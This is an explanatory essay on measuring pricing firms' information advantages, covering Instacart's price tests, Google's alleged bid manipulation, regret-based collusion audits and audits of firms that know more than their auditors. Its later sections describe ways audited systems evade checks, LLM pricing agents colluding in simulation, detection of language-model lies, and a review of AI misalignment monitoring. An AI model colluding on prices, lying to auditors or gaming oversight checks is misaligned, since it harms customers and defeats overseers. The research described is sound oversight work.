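The grocery delivery company Instacart bought the pricing firm Eversight in 2022 and used its software to run price experiments on shoppers. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), a joint investigation with Consumer Reports and the journalism nonprofit More Perfect Union, tested how much prices varied. In September 2025, volunteers put the same 18 to 20 items from the same store into their Instacart carts at the same time and sent in screenshots of the prices. The investigation ran five such tests, at three Safeway and two Target stores. Of 437 participants, 193 sent in records complete enough to analyze.

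About 74 percent of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13 percent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 percent. The same basket from a Safeway in Seattle cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, depending on the shopper.

The price of a whole basket varied by about 7 percent. Groundwork Collaborative applies this to a typical family's grocery spending to get a difference of about $1,200 a year. A family would pay that much extra only if it always got the highest prices and the comparison family always got the lowest. The tests did not follow anyone over time, so they can't show whether this happens.

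Instacart replied that it assigned customers to price tests at random and used no personal or demographic data, although brands that advertise with it may use behavioral data to choose discounts. It said that only ten retail partners ran such tests and that retailers set their own prices. But Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copies Target's public prices and adds a charge to cover its own costs, and that it had been testing the size of that charge.

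The investigation's data are consistent with random assignment. Age, race, gender and income made no significant difference to the prices people saw, and neither did past use of Instacart in the tests that recorded it. This is fairly good evidence against large differences by demographic group, though some volunteers had to open new accounts for the test, so Instacart had no shopping history for them.

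If prices were random, Instacart was testing what people would pay, not charging them according to what it already knew about them. Shoppers unknowingly supplied information that brings a seller closer to knowing how much customers value a product. Instacart advertises that the software can raise a store's sales by 1 to 3 percent and the extra profit on each additional sale by 2 to 5 percent. Those figures are the closest this case comes to an estimate of what private information is worth, but they come from the company selling the software and don't measure what shoppers lose.

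Shoppers also did not know that other people were seeing lower prices. Someone who knew that others could buy the same $4.89 box of crackers for $3.99 might not buy it. The investigation couldn't measure whether knowing this would change what people bought, because its volunteers stopped before paying.

Some of the investigation's findings concern claims about prices rather than the prices themselves. At one Safeway in Washington, D.C., every shopper could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29, $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59. This is close to a matched run, because only the claim varied. If Instacart assigned these original prices at random, it could compare sales at each one to measure how the size of the apparent discount affected purchases. The investigators could see only that the claims differed. They note that federal guidance treats a discount from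 a fictitious original price as deceptive, but they did not establish which of these original prices, if any, were real.

Instacart ended the price tests on December 22, 2025. According to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025), the tests were meant to help retailers learn what prices customers would pay. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* adds that retailers and brands can still test promotions and discounts on shoppers, so price differences like those on the ketchup may continue.

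### Google and other people's bids

When someone opens a web page, an auction often decides which ad appears. Google has run the software that publishers use to sell ad space, the exchange where the auction takes place, and a tool that bids for advertisers, so it could see bids that rival buyers and publishers could not.

A group of states led by Texas sued Google over its ad business. Fox Business' *Google's secret 'Project Bernanke' revealed in Texas antitrust case* reports that court documents describe Project Bernanke as a secret program that used data on past bids in the exchange to help Google's own buying system win auctions. AdExchanger's *More Details Revealed on Project Bernanke and Jedi Blue* reports the states' claim that, in one version, Google paid the publisher based on a lower bid than the one it used to charge the advertiser. Google then allegedly kept the difference or spent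 it on winning a later auction.

Suppose two of Google's advertisers bid $10 and $8 for an ad space, an outside buyer bids $5, and the winner is supposed to pay the second-highest bid. The publisher should receive $8. If Google leaves the $8 bid out of the auction, the publisher receives only $5. Google can still charge the winning advertiser $8 and has $3 left over. The publisher can't detect this without seeing the missing bid.

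According to Engadget's *Google allegedly gave its ad system an advantage with a special project*, an internal presentation from 2013 estimated that the program would make $230 million that year. The states' complaint, quoted in Ad Tech Explained's *Google's Project Bernanke Explained*, alleges that Google's own analysis found a drop of more than 40 percent in a publisher's revenue. The first figure is a yearly total for Google and the second is a percentage for individual publishers, so they shouldn't be treated as the gain and loss from the same trades. Some of the money may also have gone to another publisher when Google spent the difference on a later auction.

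Google acknowledged in court filings that it did not disclose details of the program to publishers. It denied having an unfair advantage and said its data were comparable to what other buying tools keep (ITPro's *Google secretly gamed its own ad system, lawsuit claims*). The states' account remains an allegation. In July 2025 a federal judge postponed the Texas jury trial until the final judgment in a separate federal case in Virginia (Berg, 2025, *Google Gets AGs' Ad Tech Trial Delayed In Texas*).

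Even if the states' allegations are all true, the $230 million would reflect more than the value of the bid data, because the alleged scheme also relied on Google's position on both sides of the auction and on publishers not knowing about it.

In the US Justice Department's Virginia case, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for publishers' ad software and ad exchanges. National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* summarizes the remedies opinion, which was unsealed on September 16, 2026. For most open auctions, the judge banned Last Look, a feature that let Google's exchange see the best competing bid before it made its own. A buyer willing to pay $10 who can see that the best rival bid is $5 can win by bidding $5.01. The summary gives no estimate of how much Google earned from this direct information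 advantage.

It does give an estimate for another banned practice, Google's Unified Pricing Rules, which stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price on Google's exchange than on others. The plaintiffs' expert estimated that ending these rules would cut the exchange's fee from 20 percent to roughly 16.6 percent. Publishers knew about the rules but had to accept them, so the difference of about 3.4 points reflects market power rather than hidden information. Google disagrees with the ruling on its publishing software and said it would appeal, according to The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds*.

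### What better field data would need

Economists call the difficulty in all these cases an identification problem. Measuring what a firm gains from private information requires knowing the price it would have charged without that information, and field data contain only the price it did charge. Several other things usually change along with the information:

observed change in price = effect of the information + effect of everything else that changed

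A firm's accounts would not show how its information affects customers, who can gain or lose a lot even when the information is worth nothing to the seller, as in the example from Bergemann and colleagues.

Randomized disclosure would solve much of this problem. The firm, or a regulator with the power to order it, would reveal the hidden fact to a randomly chosen group of people and leave the pricing system unchanged. This could work as follows in the four cases here.

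| Case | Fact to disclose | Results to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Project Deal | Which model represents each person | Price limits people set, and prices they get |
| Uber | The passenger's fare, before the driver accepts | Refused trips, drivers' hourly pay and Uber's cut |
| Instacart | The lowest price that anyone is seeing for the item | Purchases, and shoppers who leave for another store |
| Google | All the bids for a space, including any left out | Publishers' minimum prices and revenue |

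Showing fares to only half the drivers in a city could distort the comparison between the two groups. If the informed drivers refused the worst trips, those trips would go to the other half, who would then look worse off than if nobody had been told. Revealing fares in some cities and not others would avoid most of this, but would leave fewer units to compare. Since November 2025, New York has required companies to tell customers clearly when they use personal data to set a price. Comparing New York with other states might show how shoppers react to the notice, but the notice is a weak form of disclosure. Groundwork Collaborative points out that it does not specify which data the company used or whether the data raised or lowered the price.

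Outsiders can test for personalized prices without the firm's help by setting up two accounts that differ in only one respect, such as income or shopping history, and checking the price of the same item from both at the same moment. *Et Tu, Brute?* did this with simulated users. On a live system, random price tests can look like personalization. At the Seattle Safeway, 62 percent of shoppers saw a box of Wheat Thins at $4.89, 22 percent at $4.69, 8 percent at $4.31 and 8 percent at $3.99. Two identical accounts drawn at random from those groups would see different prices 55 percent of the time, so a price difference between one pair of accounts would not be evidence of personalization. With prices that variable, a tester would need nearly 120 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a personal surcharge of 10 cents.

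New test accounts are also a poor substitute for real customers, because a company may have years of purchase records for a real customer and almost nothing on a test account. Even a clear result would show only that the company used the information, since the tester would not know the company's costs or what it would have charged everyone without that information.

The remaining requirement is a log of the private information that went into each price. Brinkema ordered something close to this for most ads on open websites. Google must provide a data file for each ad it serves, showing the candidate prices, any adjustments, and why the winning ad won. A similar log for a pricing system would also need the data behind each adjustment, such as a customer's purchase history or a rival's past bids. Its fields should keep the same definitions over time, unlike the fare field in Uber's records.

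An auditor with access to both the system and the log could rerun a real transaction with one input removed. This would be a matched run on an actual customer, and the change in price would measure the effect of that input. But the rerun would hold the customer's behavior fixed. A publisher who learned that Google was leaving out bids might raise its minimum price or move to another exchange, and a log of past auctions would not include that response.

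## Auditing an agent from its transaction records

A regulator needs a test to make use of a log of prices. The most developed test for pricing algorithms comes from *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) and a follow-up, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025). The test measures regret, which is how much more a seller would have earned by replacing its past prices according to some rule.

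The test is meant to detect collusion, in which competitors keep prices higher than each would choose in its own interest. US courts generally require evidence of an agreement, but algorithms can arrive at high prices without one. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes a simulation in which two copies of a simple learning algorithm learned to punish each other's price cuts, which kept prices high. Nobody had programmed them to do this, so reading their code would reveal no intent to collude, as Hartline (2026) points out in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*. Laboratory tests can also mislead, because an algorithm may behave differently with real customers than with simulated ones. The 2024 paper therefore proposed testing the records of actual sales.

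### Two kinds of regret

Suppose a seller with a unit cost of *c* posts the price *p*ₜ in round *t*. Let *x*ₜ(*p*) be the quantity it would have sold at any price *p*, so that its profit would have been *u*ₜ(*p*) = (*p* − *c*) × *x*ₜ(*p*). Over *T* rounds, the two measures are

best-in-hindsight regret = the maximum, over all single prices *q*, of (1/*T*) × the sum over *t* of [*u*ₜ(*q*) − *u*ₜ(*p*ₜ)]

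calibrated regret = the maximum, over all replacement rules *σ*, of (1/*T*) × the sum over *t* of [*u*ₜ(*σ*(*p*ₜ)) − *u*ₜ(*p*ₜ)]

A replacement rule assigns a new price to each price the seller used, such as "charge $9 wherever you charged $10, and leave $8 alone". Calibrated regret, which computer scientists also call swap regret, is never negative, because a rule can leave every price unchanged. It is also never smaller than best-in-hindsight regret, because a rule can also change every price to the same one.

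Hartline and colleagues show why the difference matters with an example of two competing sellers. Seller 1's cost is 10 cents and seller 2's is 20 cents. Each customer values each product at a random amount between zero and $1, and buys whichever offers the larger gain. In equilibrium, the sellers charge about 50 and 55 cents. By colluding, they could charge about 60 and 66 cents and earn more in total.

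Now suppose seller 1 can recognize customers who value both products at 50 cents or less. It charges them 30 cents and charges everyone else 66 cents, the same as seller 2. This earns seller 1 an average of 17.8 cents per customer. The best single price, 52 cents, would have earned 17.7 cents, so seller 1 has no best-in-hindsight regret. But changing only the 66-cent price to 60 cents would have earned 19.1 cents, and changing it to 52 cents would have earned 19.7. Seller 1's calibrated regret is therefore about 1.9 cents per customer. Best-in-hindsight regret doesn't detect that seller 1 isn't competing for the other customers, because its extra earnings from recognizing low-value customers make up for the loss.

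### How an opponent can manipulate the weaker measure

Even without private information, a seller with no best-in-hindsight regret may be responding badly to its market. Hartline explains this with a game in which a learner has three actions and its opponent switches moves halfway through. With 100 rounds, the learner's payoffs are as follows.

| Learner's action | Payoff per round, rounds 1 to 50 | Payoff per round, rounds 51 to 100 |
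|---|---|---|
| A | Slightly above 0 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Many common algorithms favor whichever action has the best total so far. Such a learner starts with A and switches to C soon after round 50. It never switches to B, because B's total has fallen to −50 and only returns to zero at the end. The learner finishes with about zero, as good as any single action, so it has no best-in-hindsight regret. However, B would have earned 1 in nearly every round the learner played C, so the learner's calibrated regret is almost 1/2 per round. A learner that kept a separate score for the rounds it played C would have detected B's advantage quickly.

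The opponent earns nearly 1 per round on average from the learner's mistake. If the learner always played a best response, the opponent could not average more than zero with any fixed strategy. In the 2025 paper, Hartline and colleagues construct a pricing game with the same weakness. One seller manipulates another into charging more than the equilibrium price for a substantial fraction of the rounds. Both sellers earn more than they would in equilibrium, and each seller's best-in-hindsight regret approaches zero, so a regulator who relied on that measure would pass them both.

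### Why low calibrated regret counts as competition

A colluding seller charges more than is in its own interest, given what the others charge. A seller whose prices are a best response to the market does not do this, so Hartline and colleagues treat a best response as sufficient proof of competition. Any seller can meet this standard with known algorithms, whatever its competitors do.

If every seller's calibrated regret approaches zero, the record of their prices approaches a correlated equilibrium of the one-round game. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator could draw a set of prices at random and privately recommend one to each seller, and no seller would gain by departing from its recommendation. Threats of a later price war cannot sustain these prices because the game has only one round.

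Prices can stay high even when one seller has low regret. Quanta Magazine reports a result by Natalie Collina, Eshwar Arunachaleswaran, Aaron Roth and two colleagues, in which one seller uses an algorithm with no calibrated regret and the other draws its prices at random from a fixed mix weighted toward high ones. The first seller responds by raising its prices, and the second profits by occasionally undercutting it. Both earn nearly the same, and neither would gain by switching algorithms, so customers keep paying high prices.

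Hartline and colleagues reply that the second seller has calibrated regret and would fail the audit. Hartline would ban every pricing algorithm that does not keep this regret low. Roth is less sure. He told Quanta Magazine that "one way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb", and incompetence has not historically been illegal. The audit can't distinguish a colluding seller from an incompetent one, which the 2025 paper argues is acceptable because good algorithms are readily available.

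### How the audit works

The refined audit has four steps.

1. In each round, the seller logs the probability with which it might have posted each price, the price it actually drew, and the quantity it sold.
2. The auditor estimates how much the seller would have sold at its other prices.
3. The auditor calculates calibrated regret for every cost the seller might plausibly have, and keeps the lowest figure. This is the plausible regret.
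4. The auditor adds a margin for error. The seller fails if the total is more than twice a target level, *r*.

The second step relies on the seller varying its prices at random. Suppose it posts $10 with 90 percent probability and $9 with 10 percent probability. In 100 rounds, it posts $9 about ten times and sells one unit each time. The auditor divides each of these sales by 0.1, counting it as ten units, and counts zero for the other rounds. The average is about one unit per round, which matches the actual demand at $9.

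The 2024 version required sellers to give every allowed price some chance of being posted in every round. Almost any good algorithm could meet this requirement by occasionally picking a price at random. With ten prices, giving each an extra 0.1 percent chance would add at most 1 percent of the highest price to the seller's regret. Still, a seller may have good reasons never to post certain prices, so the 2025 version dropped the requirement.

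The auditor resolves uncertainty about costs in the seller's favor, but where the seller had no chance of posting a price, the auditor now assumes the highest demand that the records allow. Demand can't rise with price, so this is the demand at the next lower price that the seller might have posted, or full demand if there is no such price. Hartline and colleagues call regret calculated this way pessimistic regret. If a seller always charges $9 and sells one unit, the auditor assumes that $12 would have sold one unit too, so the regret is $3. The seller can disprove this only by sometimes charging $12.

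A pass applies only to the period the records cover. Hartline and colleagues accept that a seller who tossed a coin to choose between a colluding and a competitive algorithm would pass if the coin selected the competitive one. They prove that no test based on such records could reliably measure the regret of the algorithm as a whole.

### The cost problem

Giving sellers the benefit of the doubt about costs creates a loophole. Suppose a price of $10 sells half a unit per round and a price of $9 sells one. With no costs, a seller who charges $10 earns $5 when it could have earned $9, so its regret is $4. If its cost is *c*, its regret is

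(9 − *c*) − (10 − *c*)/2 = 4 − *c*/2

until this reaches zero at a cost of $8. A seller with no costs therefore passes if the auditor accepts a claimed cost of $8 or more. If the auditor accepts no more than $6, the plausible regret is still $1.

An algorithm can reach such an outcome even if its owner enters the true cost. In the 2025 paper, Hartline and colleagues simulated the market with costs of 10 and 20 cents and sellers that used a method called Q-learning. Each seller keeps a running score for every price, usually posts the highest-scoring one, and tries a random price 1 percent of the time. They ran 100 simulations of a million rounds each. The sellers mostly ended up charging 60 and 65 cents, compared with 50 and 55 cents in the most profitable equilibrium.

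Seller 1's estimated regret was about 1.2 cents per round at its true cost of 10 cents, but only about 0.3 cents at an assumed cost of 30 cents. With a pass mark of 0.6 cents, seller 1 would fail if the auditor knew its cost and pass if the auditor considered 30 cents plausible. Regret was small even at the true cost because the high prices raised profits by only 6 or 7 percent.

The proposed remedy is to limit the range of costs that the auditor accepts. US antitrust law bans some practices outright and judges others under the rule of reason, which considers their purpose and effects in a particular market. Hartline and colleagues suggest requiring the audit outright and using the rule of reason to decide which costs are believable. Vendors of pricing software could also be required to log the cost that each seller entered. The logs would help with honest sellers whose algorithms find high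 prices, but not with a seller who enters a false cost. The paper does not count entering a false cost as *algorithmic* collusion.

### How many records the audit needs

The comparison with 0.6 cents leaves out the margin for error from the fourth step. At 95 percent confidence, the published formula gives a margin of over $100 per round for this simulation, although the product never costs more than 95 cents. Every seller would fail, whatever it charged. The margin is so large because each price other than the seller's favorite had about a 0.05 percent chance of being posted, and demand estimates are unreliable when prices are rarely posted. The point about costs still holds, but a million rounds are far too few to apply the audit as written.

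More experimentation reduces the data requirement but does not remove it. With only five prices of up to $1, each posted at least 5 percent of the time, and a target regret of 1 cent, the formula guarantees a reliable result after about 1.5 billion rounds. With fewer than about 380 million rounds, the margin alone exceeds the pass mark. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits online markets with very large numbers of transactions, and list reducing the data requirement as an open problem.

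*Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) applies a related test to real auctions for contracts in Japan. Few losing bids tended to fall just above the winning bid. A firm that can expect such a gap could ask for a little more and still win, so it is not bidding in its own interest. In extreme cases, this pattern is inconsistent with competition whatever the bidders know. The test allows a firm's costs to change between auctions, but it requires every bidder's bids, while the Hartline audit requires only one seller's records.

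*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) simulates a market where language models set prices and a regulator imposes penalties based on expected damages. Relative to the sellers' profits, these penalties were concentrated in periods when prices stayed above equilibrium, and they fell as prices came down. Like Liang and Xu's audit, this method requires a computed equilibrium for comparison.

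### Why a seller who reads its customers passes

The regret audit is designed to let sellers use private information. A hotel in a business district may charge more on weekdays because demand is higher, and Hartline and colleagues argue that no reasonable definition of collusion could forbid this. The auditor sees only the prices, not the information behind them. A seller passes if it made the best use of the information its prices reveal it had.

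This makes the audit unsuitable for detecting an information advantage. Suppose rice costs a seller $1.00 a bag, and equal numbers of customers would pay up to $1.20, $1.60 and $2.00. The next table compares three sellers.

| Seller | Prices charged | Seller's profit per customer | Customers' average gain | Calibrated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know the limits | $1.60 | $0.40 | $0.13 | $0 |
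| Knows the limits and charges them | $1.20, $1.60, $2.00 | $0.60 | $0 | $0 |
| Knows the limits and splits the surplus | $1.10, $1.30, $1.50 | $0.30 | $0.30 | $0.30 |

The second seller takes the whole surplus, like the seller in the uniform pricing example who sees every value. It has no regret because each price is a best response to the customer who is offered it. It would have to try some higher prices to pass the refined audit, since the auditor would otherwise assume that a customer who paid $1.60 would have paid $2.00. It would lose a few sales this way but could still charge most customers their limit.

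The third seller fails, although its customers do best. Everyone who paid $1.50 would have paid $2.00, so its prices show that it had information it did not fully use. No claimed cost would remove this regret, because the seller would have sold just as many bags at the higher prices. Hartline and colleagues would say that the seller fails to optimize, and they think no profit-seeking firm has a good reason for that. But a firm might have promised its customers not to use their data against them, and a rule requiring low calibrated regret would penalize it for keeping that promise.

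### Negative regret as a sign of useful information

Best-in-hindsight regret is more informative here. The second rice seller earns $0.60 per customer and the best single price would earn $0.40, so the seller's regret is −$0.20. In this example, the seller's private information is also worth 20 cents per customer.

*The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) develops this interpretation. A player with no calibrated regret fully uses the information that its actions reveal, and it profits from that information if its best-in-hindsight regret is negative. Of the published extensions to the audit, this one comes closest to measuring an information advantage from the same records.

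However, an agent can also profit from public information. The business hotel earns more by varying its prices than it could with any single price, although its guests and competitors all know what day it is. The 2026 paper proves that, in some games, a player with no calibrated regret cannot avoid profiting from information. In an example much like the one with actions A, B and C, conditions change halfway through 100 rounds. A player with no calibrated regret must earn at least 25 points, while no single action earns more than zero. The player earns these points by noticing the change, without any private information. Hartline and colleagues use this result to argue for testing the outcomes of pricing algorithms instead of banning all information exchange between them.

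The figure also depends on the seller's cost. If the auditor knows only that the rice costs the seller between $0 and $1.20, the second seller's gain from varying its prices could be between 13 and 40 cents per customer. Negative regret measures only the seller's gain, so it doesn't show that customers lose an average of 13 cents compared with the single price of $1.60.

### Records for a test of information advantage

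Measuring an information advantage would require records that the regret audit does not collect. The design below is an inference from the experiments and field cases described so far, not an established method.

The log of private inputs suggested for the field cases would have to cover everything the agent knew or had inferred about the customer, not just obvious facts such as income. Alavi and Nozari cite Shiller (2020), who found that browsing histories alone are very effective for approximating customers' reservation prices. For a language-model agent, the log would have to include the full prompt, any files or databases the agent consulted, and the model version.

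The firm could then recalculate each price several times with and without these inputs. Comparing only the average prices would not be enough. In the rice example, private information lowers the price by 40 cents for one customer, leaves it unchanged for the second, and raises it by 40 cents for the third. The average change is zero, but the seller gains and the customers lose their entire surplus.

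The auditor therefore needs to know what customers would have bought at the other price. The most reliable way to find out is to charge a random group of customers the price calculated without private inputs, and log who was in it. In the rice example, this group would yield an average profit of $0.40 and the others $0.60. The difference is the value of the seller's private information. About 40 customers in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If the difference were only 2 cents and profits varied just as much, the auditor would need about 3,700 in each group. That is far fewer than the regret audit needs, because the auditor is comparing two ways of setting prices instead of every possible replacement for every price.

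Without a random group, the auditor could compare customers whose records differ only in the private input, such as two shoppers who want the same item on the same day but have different purchase histories. This evidence is weaker because the customers may also differ in ways the log does not record.

Estimating what customers lose requires some random variation in prices as well. Customers' average gain at a given price can be estimated from how many of them would still buy at higher prices:

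customers' average gain = the sum, over each step up in price, of (the size of the step × the share who would still buy after it)

At $1.60, the next price increase is 40 cents, and a third of the rice customers would still buy after it, so the average gain across all rice customers is 13 cents. When the seller charges each customer their limit, nobody would buy after a further increase, so the gain is zero. The auditor would have to make this calculation separately for customers with different private inputs. The auditor can't use the seller's profits instead. According to Alavi and Nozari's summary, Dubé and Misra (2023) estimated that personalized pricing raised sellers' profits substantially but had ambiguous effects on customers.

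The log should also include the cost that the seller entered into its pricing system, as Hartline and colleagues propose, because profits can't be calculated without it. The comparison requires a complete list of private inputs. If a firm left browsing history off the list, its system would use that history in both calculations, and the measured advantage would be too small.

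## Auditing when the audited party knows more than the auditor

To measure an information advantage from a pricing log, an auditor needs a complete list of the private inputs behind each price, and the firm under audit writes that list. The firm also knows its own costs and software better than any outsider, and it usually benefits from a good result. Audits therefore involve information asymmetry too, since the auditor knows less than the firm.

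### What the firm controls

Payoffs are the easiest input to misreport. If the rice seller that charges $1.95 reports a cost of $1.90 instead of $1.00, its share of the surplus appears to be 50 percent instead of 95 percent. The regret audit has a similar weakness, as do equilibrium audits of negotiators, which need both sides' payoffs.

Equilibrium measures also depend, sometimes heavily, on what the uninformed side initially believed, and the firm often holds the best evidence of those beliefs in its chat logs and market research. A car dealer could make its silence about faults look almost harmless by claiming that customers had expected most of its cars to be faulty.

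An incomplete list of private inputs can hide an advantage completely. Suppose the rice seller can work out each customer's limit from either purchase history or browsing history, but lists only purchase history. When the auditor removes that input, prices don't change, so the seller's private information appears to be worth nothing.

Finally, the auditor may test a different agent from the one customers deal with. A firm that trained its seller for profit, as Miceli-Barone and colleagues did, could submit the untrained version and look much more restrained than it was.

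Such errors can occur without bad faith. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, mention a study of Facebook and political polarization in 2020, during which the platform changed its algorithm without notice. They also note that mistakes in the data platforms share have undermined published research.

### Why a public test set is not enough

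Godinot and colleagues also describe a case that seems to have been deliberate. According to a 2025 Reuters report, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to search its public ad library for scam ads. Meta then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads it found. The regulators saw fewer scams, and Meta avoided the cost of checking its advertisers systematically.

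*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves that this problem is general. It considers an auditor who sends a platform a set of cases and checks whether the answers treat two groups equally and whether they are plausible given what the auditor knows about the task. If the platform knows how the auditor judges plausibility, it can always give answers that pass both checks. Such answers must exist, since otherwise the auditor could have concluded that the platform was unfair without asking it anything. A public test set of any size therefore offers no protection.

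Their defense is for the auditor to collect records privately, with the correct answer for each. The auditor flags the platform if

share of answers that contradict the private records > *τ*

where *τ* is an allowance for honest mistakes. One way to set it is to use the error rate of the best available model for the task.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested this defense on two tasks, predicting who had a job from census records and predicting features such as a smile from photos of celebrities. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of positive answers. Platforms that altered their answers could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points. Increasing the size of the audit from 100 to 5,000 records reduced the unfairness that a platform could hide to zero in only one of four cases, the prediction of smiles. Smiles are easy to recognize, so honest models make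 few mistakes and the allowance can be small. In the other cases, false answers could pass for ordinary errors.

In the paper's model, the auditor also has no chance of detecting manipulation if its own records show no difference between the groups, because altering answers to look fair moves them closer to those records.

### Hiding the questions

The method in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits* prevents the firm from learning which of its answers the auditor will use.

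1. The auditor and the firm agree on a large pool of cases.
2. The firm answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the answers, so that it can't change them later.
3. The auditor draws a random sample of cases and fetches only those answers. It uses private information retrieval, a technique for reading entries in a database without revealing to the owner which ones.
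4. The auditor calculates the measure of interest from the sample. It also checks the answers to a few "canaries", which are cases where it already knows what the system really answers, for instance from using the public service.

The auditor catches the firm if the firm has altered the answer to at least one canary. The probability of this is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q* × *m*/*n*)^*k*

where *k* is the number of canaries, *n* is the number of answers the firm could have altered, and *m* is the number it did alter. The remaining symbol, *q*, is the probability that a canary looks like any other case to the firm. In an ordinary audit, *n* is the size of the audit set. When the questions are hidden, it is the size of the whole pool.

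One of their examples uses COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants that researchers often use to study predictions of reoffending. The model's rates of positive predictions for two racial groups differ by 16.4 percentage points, and the firm wants to hide half of this. If it knows the 1,389 questions, it has to alter at least 39 answers. With 50 canaries and *q* at 0.8, the auditor catches it with probability

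1 − (1 − 0.8 × 39/1,389)^50 = 67.9%

For hidden questions and a pool of 2,778 cases, Godinot and colleagues assume that the firm alters 156 answers, which raises the probability to 90.0 percent.

This improvement arises because the firm doesn't know which sample the auditor will draw, so it has to leave a safety margin. The larger pool doesn't contribute, since hiding half of the difference across all of it would take about 78 changes, the same fraction as 39 out of 1,389. The published formula for the margin is very cautious. In all seven test cases, it requires more than the firm could achieve even by eliminating the difference, so the firm is assumed to eliminate it. Eliminating the difference instead of halving it doubles the fraction of altered answers, which accounts for the whole improvement.

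A firm that accepted a one-in-five chance of failing would not need to alter as many answers. By a rough calculation, it would alter about 94 in the COMPAS example, and the auditor would catch it about 75 percent of the time. Hiding the questions still helps, but less than the published figures suggest.

Both methods have trouble catching the firm when the difference is small. In a dataset of Twitter posts with a difference of 0.8 percentage points and one group making up 8 percent of cases, 50 canaries caught the firm 1.5 percent of the time when the questions were known and 2.8 percent when they were hidden.

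### Receipts as canaries

Both papers test fairness, so using their methods to measure an information advantage is an extension. Godinot and colleagues expect their method to work for other measures, as long as the auditor can calculate how much one false answer could change the result.

In a pricing audit, a canary could be a receipt that a customer gives the auditor. Suppose the rice seller wants its private information to appear to be worth 10 cents per customer instead of 20. If each false answer changes a reported price from $2.00 to $1.60, the seller has to falsify a quarter of its answers. With ten receipts that the seller could not identify, the auditor would catch it 94 percent of the time. Each receipt has to come from an audited transaction. A similar customer's receipt would not work on a platform like Instacart, where shoppers could see different prices for the same item at the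 same moment.

However, receipts can verify only half of a matched run. The auditor also needs the price that the system would have charged without the private information, and customers have no receipts for that price because they never paid it. A firm could report every real price truthfully and still falsely claim that it would have charged nearly the same prices without that information. This is another reason to charge a random group of customers the price calculated without private inputs, because those customers would have receipts for it.

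### Trading access for data and computing power

Firms often resist giving auditors access to the inside of a model, so auditors need to know what they could use instead. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, its level of access to the audited model, and the number of the model's answers it had. At the lowest level of access, an auditor saw only the model's answers. Higher levels added the model's numerical confidence and then its hidden layers, the intermediate calculations between input and answer.

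The auditor had three tasks. The first was to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The second was to detect when a firm had passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. The third was to tell whether a language model's reply was a lie. The scores for the last two tasks are the probability that the auditor rates a dishonest answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

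| Task | Effect of more answers | Effect of a larger auditor | Effect of more access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a difference between groups | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 for the larger auditors | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detecting substituted answers | Helps up to about 100 per model, if the auditor has some access | Rarely helps | Average score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 |
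| Detecting lies | Score rises by 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Score rises by at most 0.035 when data are plentiful | The first visible hidden layer adds 0.13, and each further one at most 0.01 |

The resources can partly replace each other. For the difference between groups, a large auditor with 100 answers did well without any access. For lies, even 30 times as many conversations did not fully make up for a lack of access. An auditor with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers scored 0.90, while one with 100 conversations and one hidden layer scored 0.92.

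Access mattered most for detecting substituted answers. An auditor that saw only the answers did no better than chance, regardless of the auditor's size or the number of answers it saw. Goyal and colleagues chose false answers that looked plausible, so the auditor couldn't tell from a yes or no alone whether an answer had been substituted. Seeing the hidden layer closest to the input helped, probably because that layer retains traces of the input the model actually processed. But an average score of 0.69 is far from reliable, and these models were tiny, with only five inputs each.

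Outsiders without access may still be able to detect false answers. The auditors in this test had no independent knowledge of what any model had really answered. Canaries and receipts provide that knowledge, so an auditor with a few dozen receipts might detect false price reports without seeing inside the system.

Detecting lies is harder than it appears from the table. With full access and the most data, the auditors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, a false answer given on instruction. On other kinds of lies, such as denying knowledge of a fact, they averaged only 0.67, and more training data often lowered that average. A regulator who trained a detector on sales agents' false claims about costs could not assume it would also catch false claims about stock or product defects.

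### What outside reviewers have been allowed to see

Recent reviews of AI developers show how much an outsider's conclusions can depend on what the developer shares. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither.

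Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and not because of Anthropic's safeguards. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

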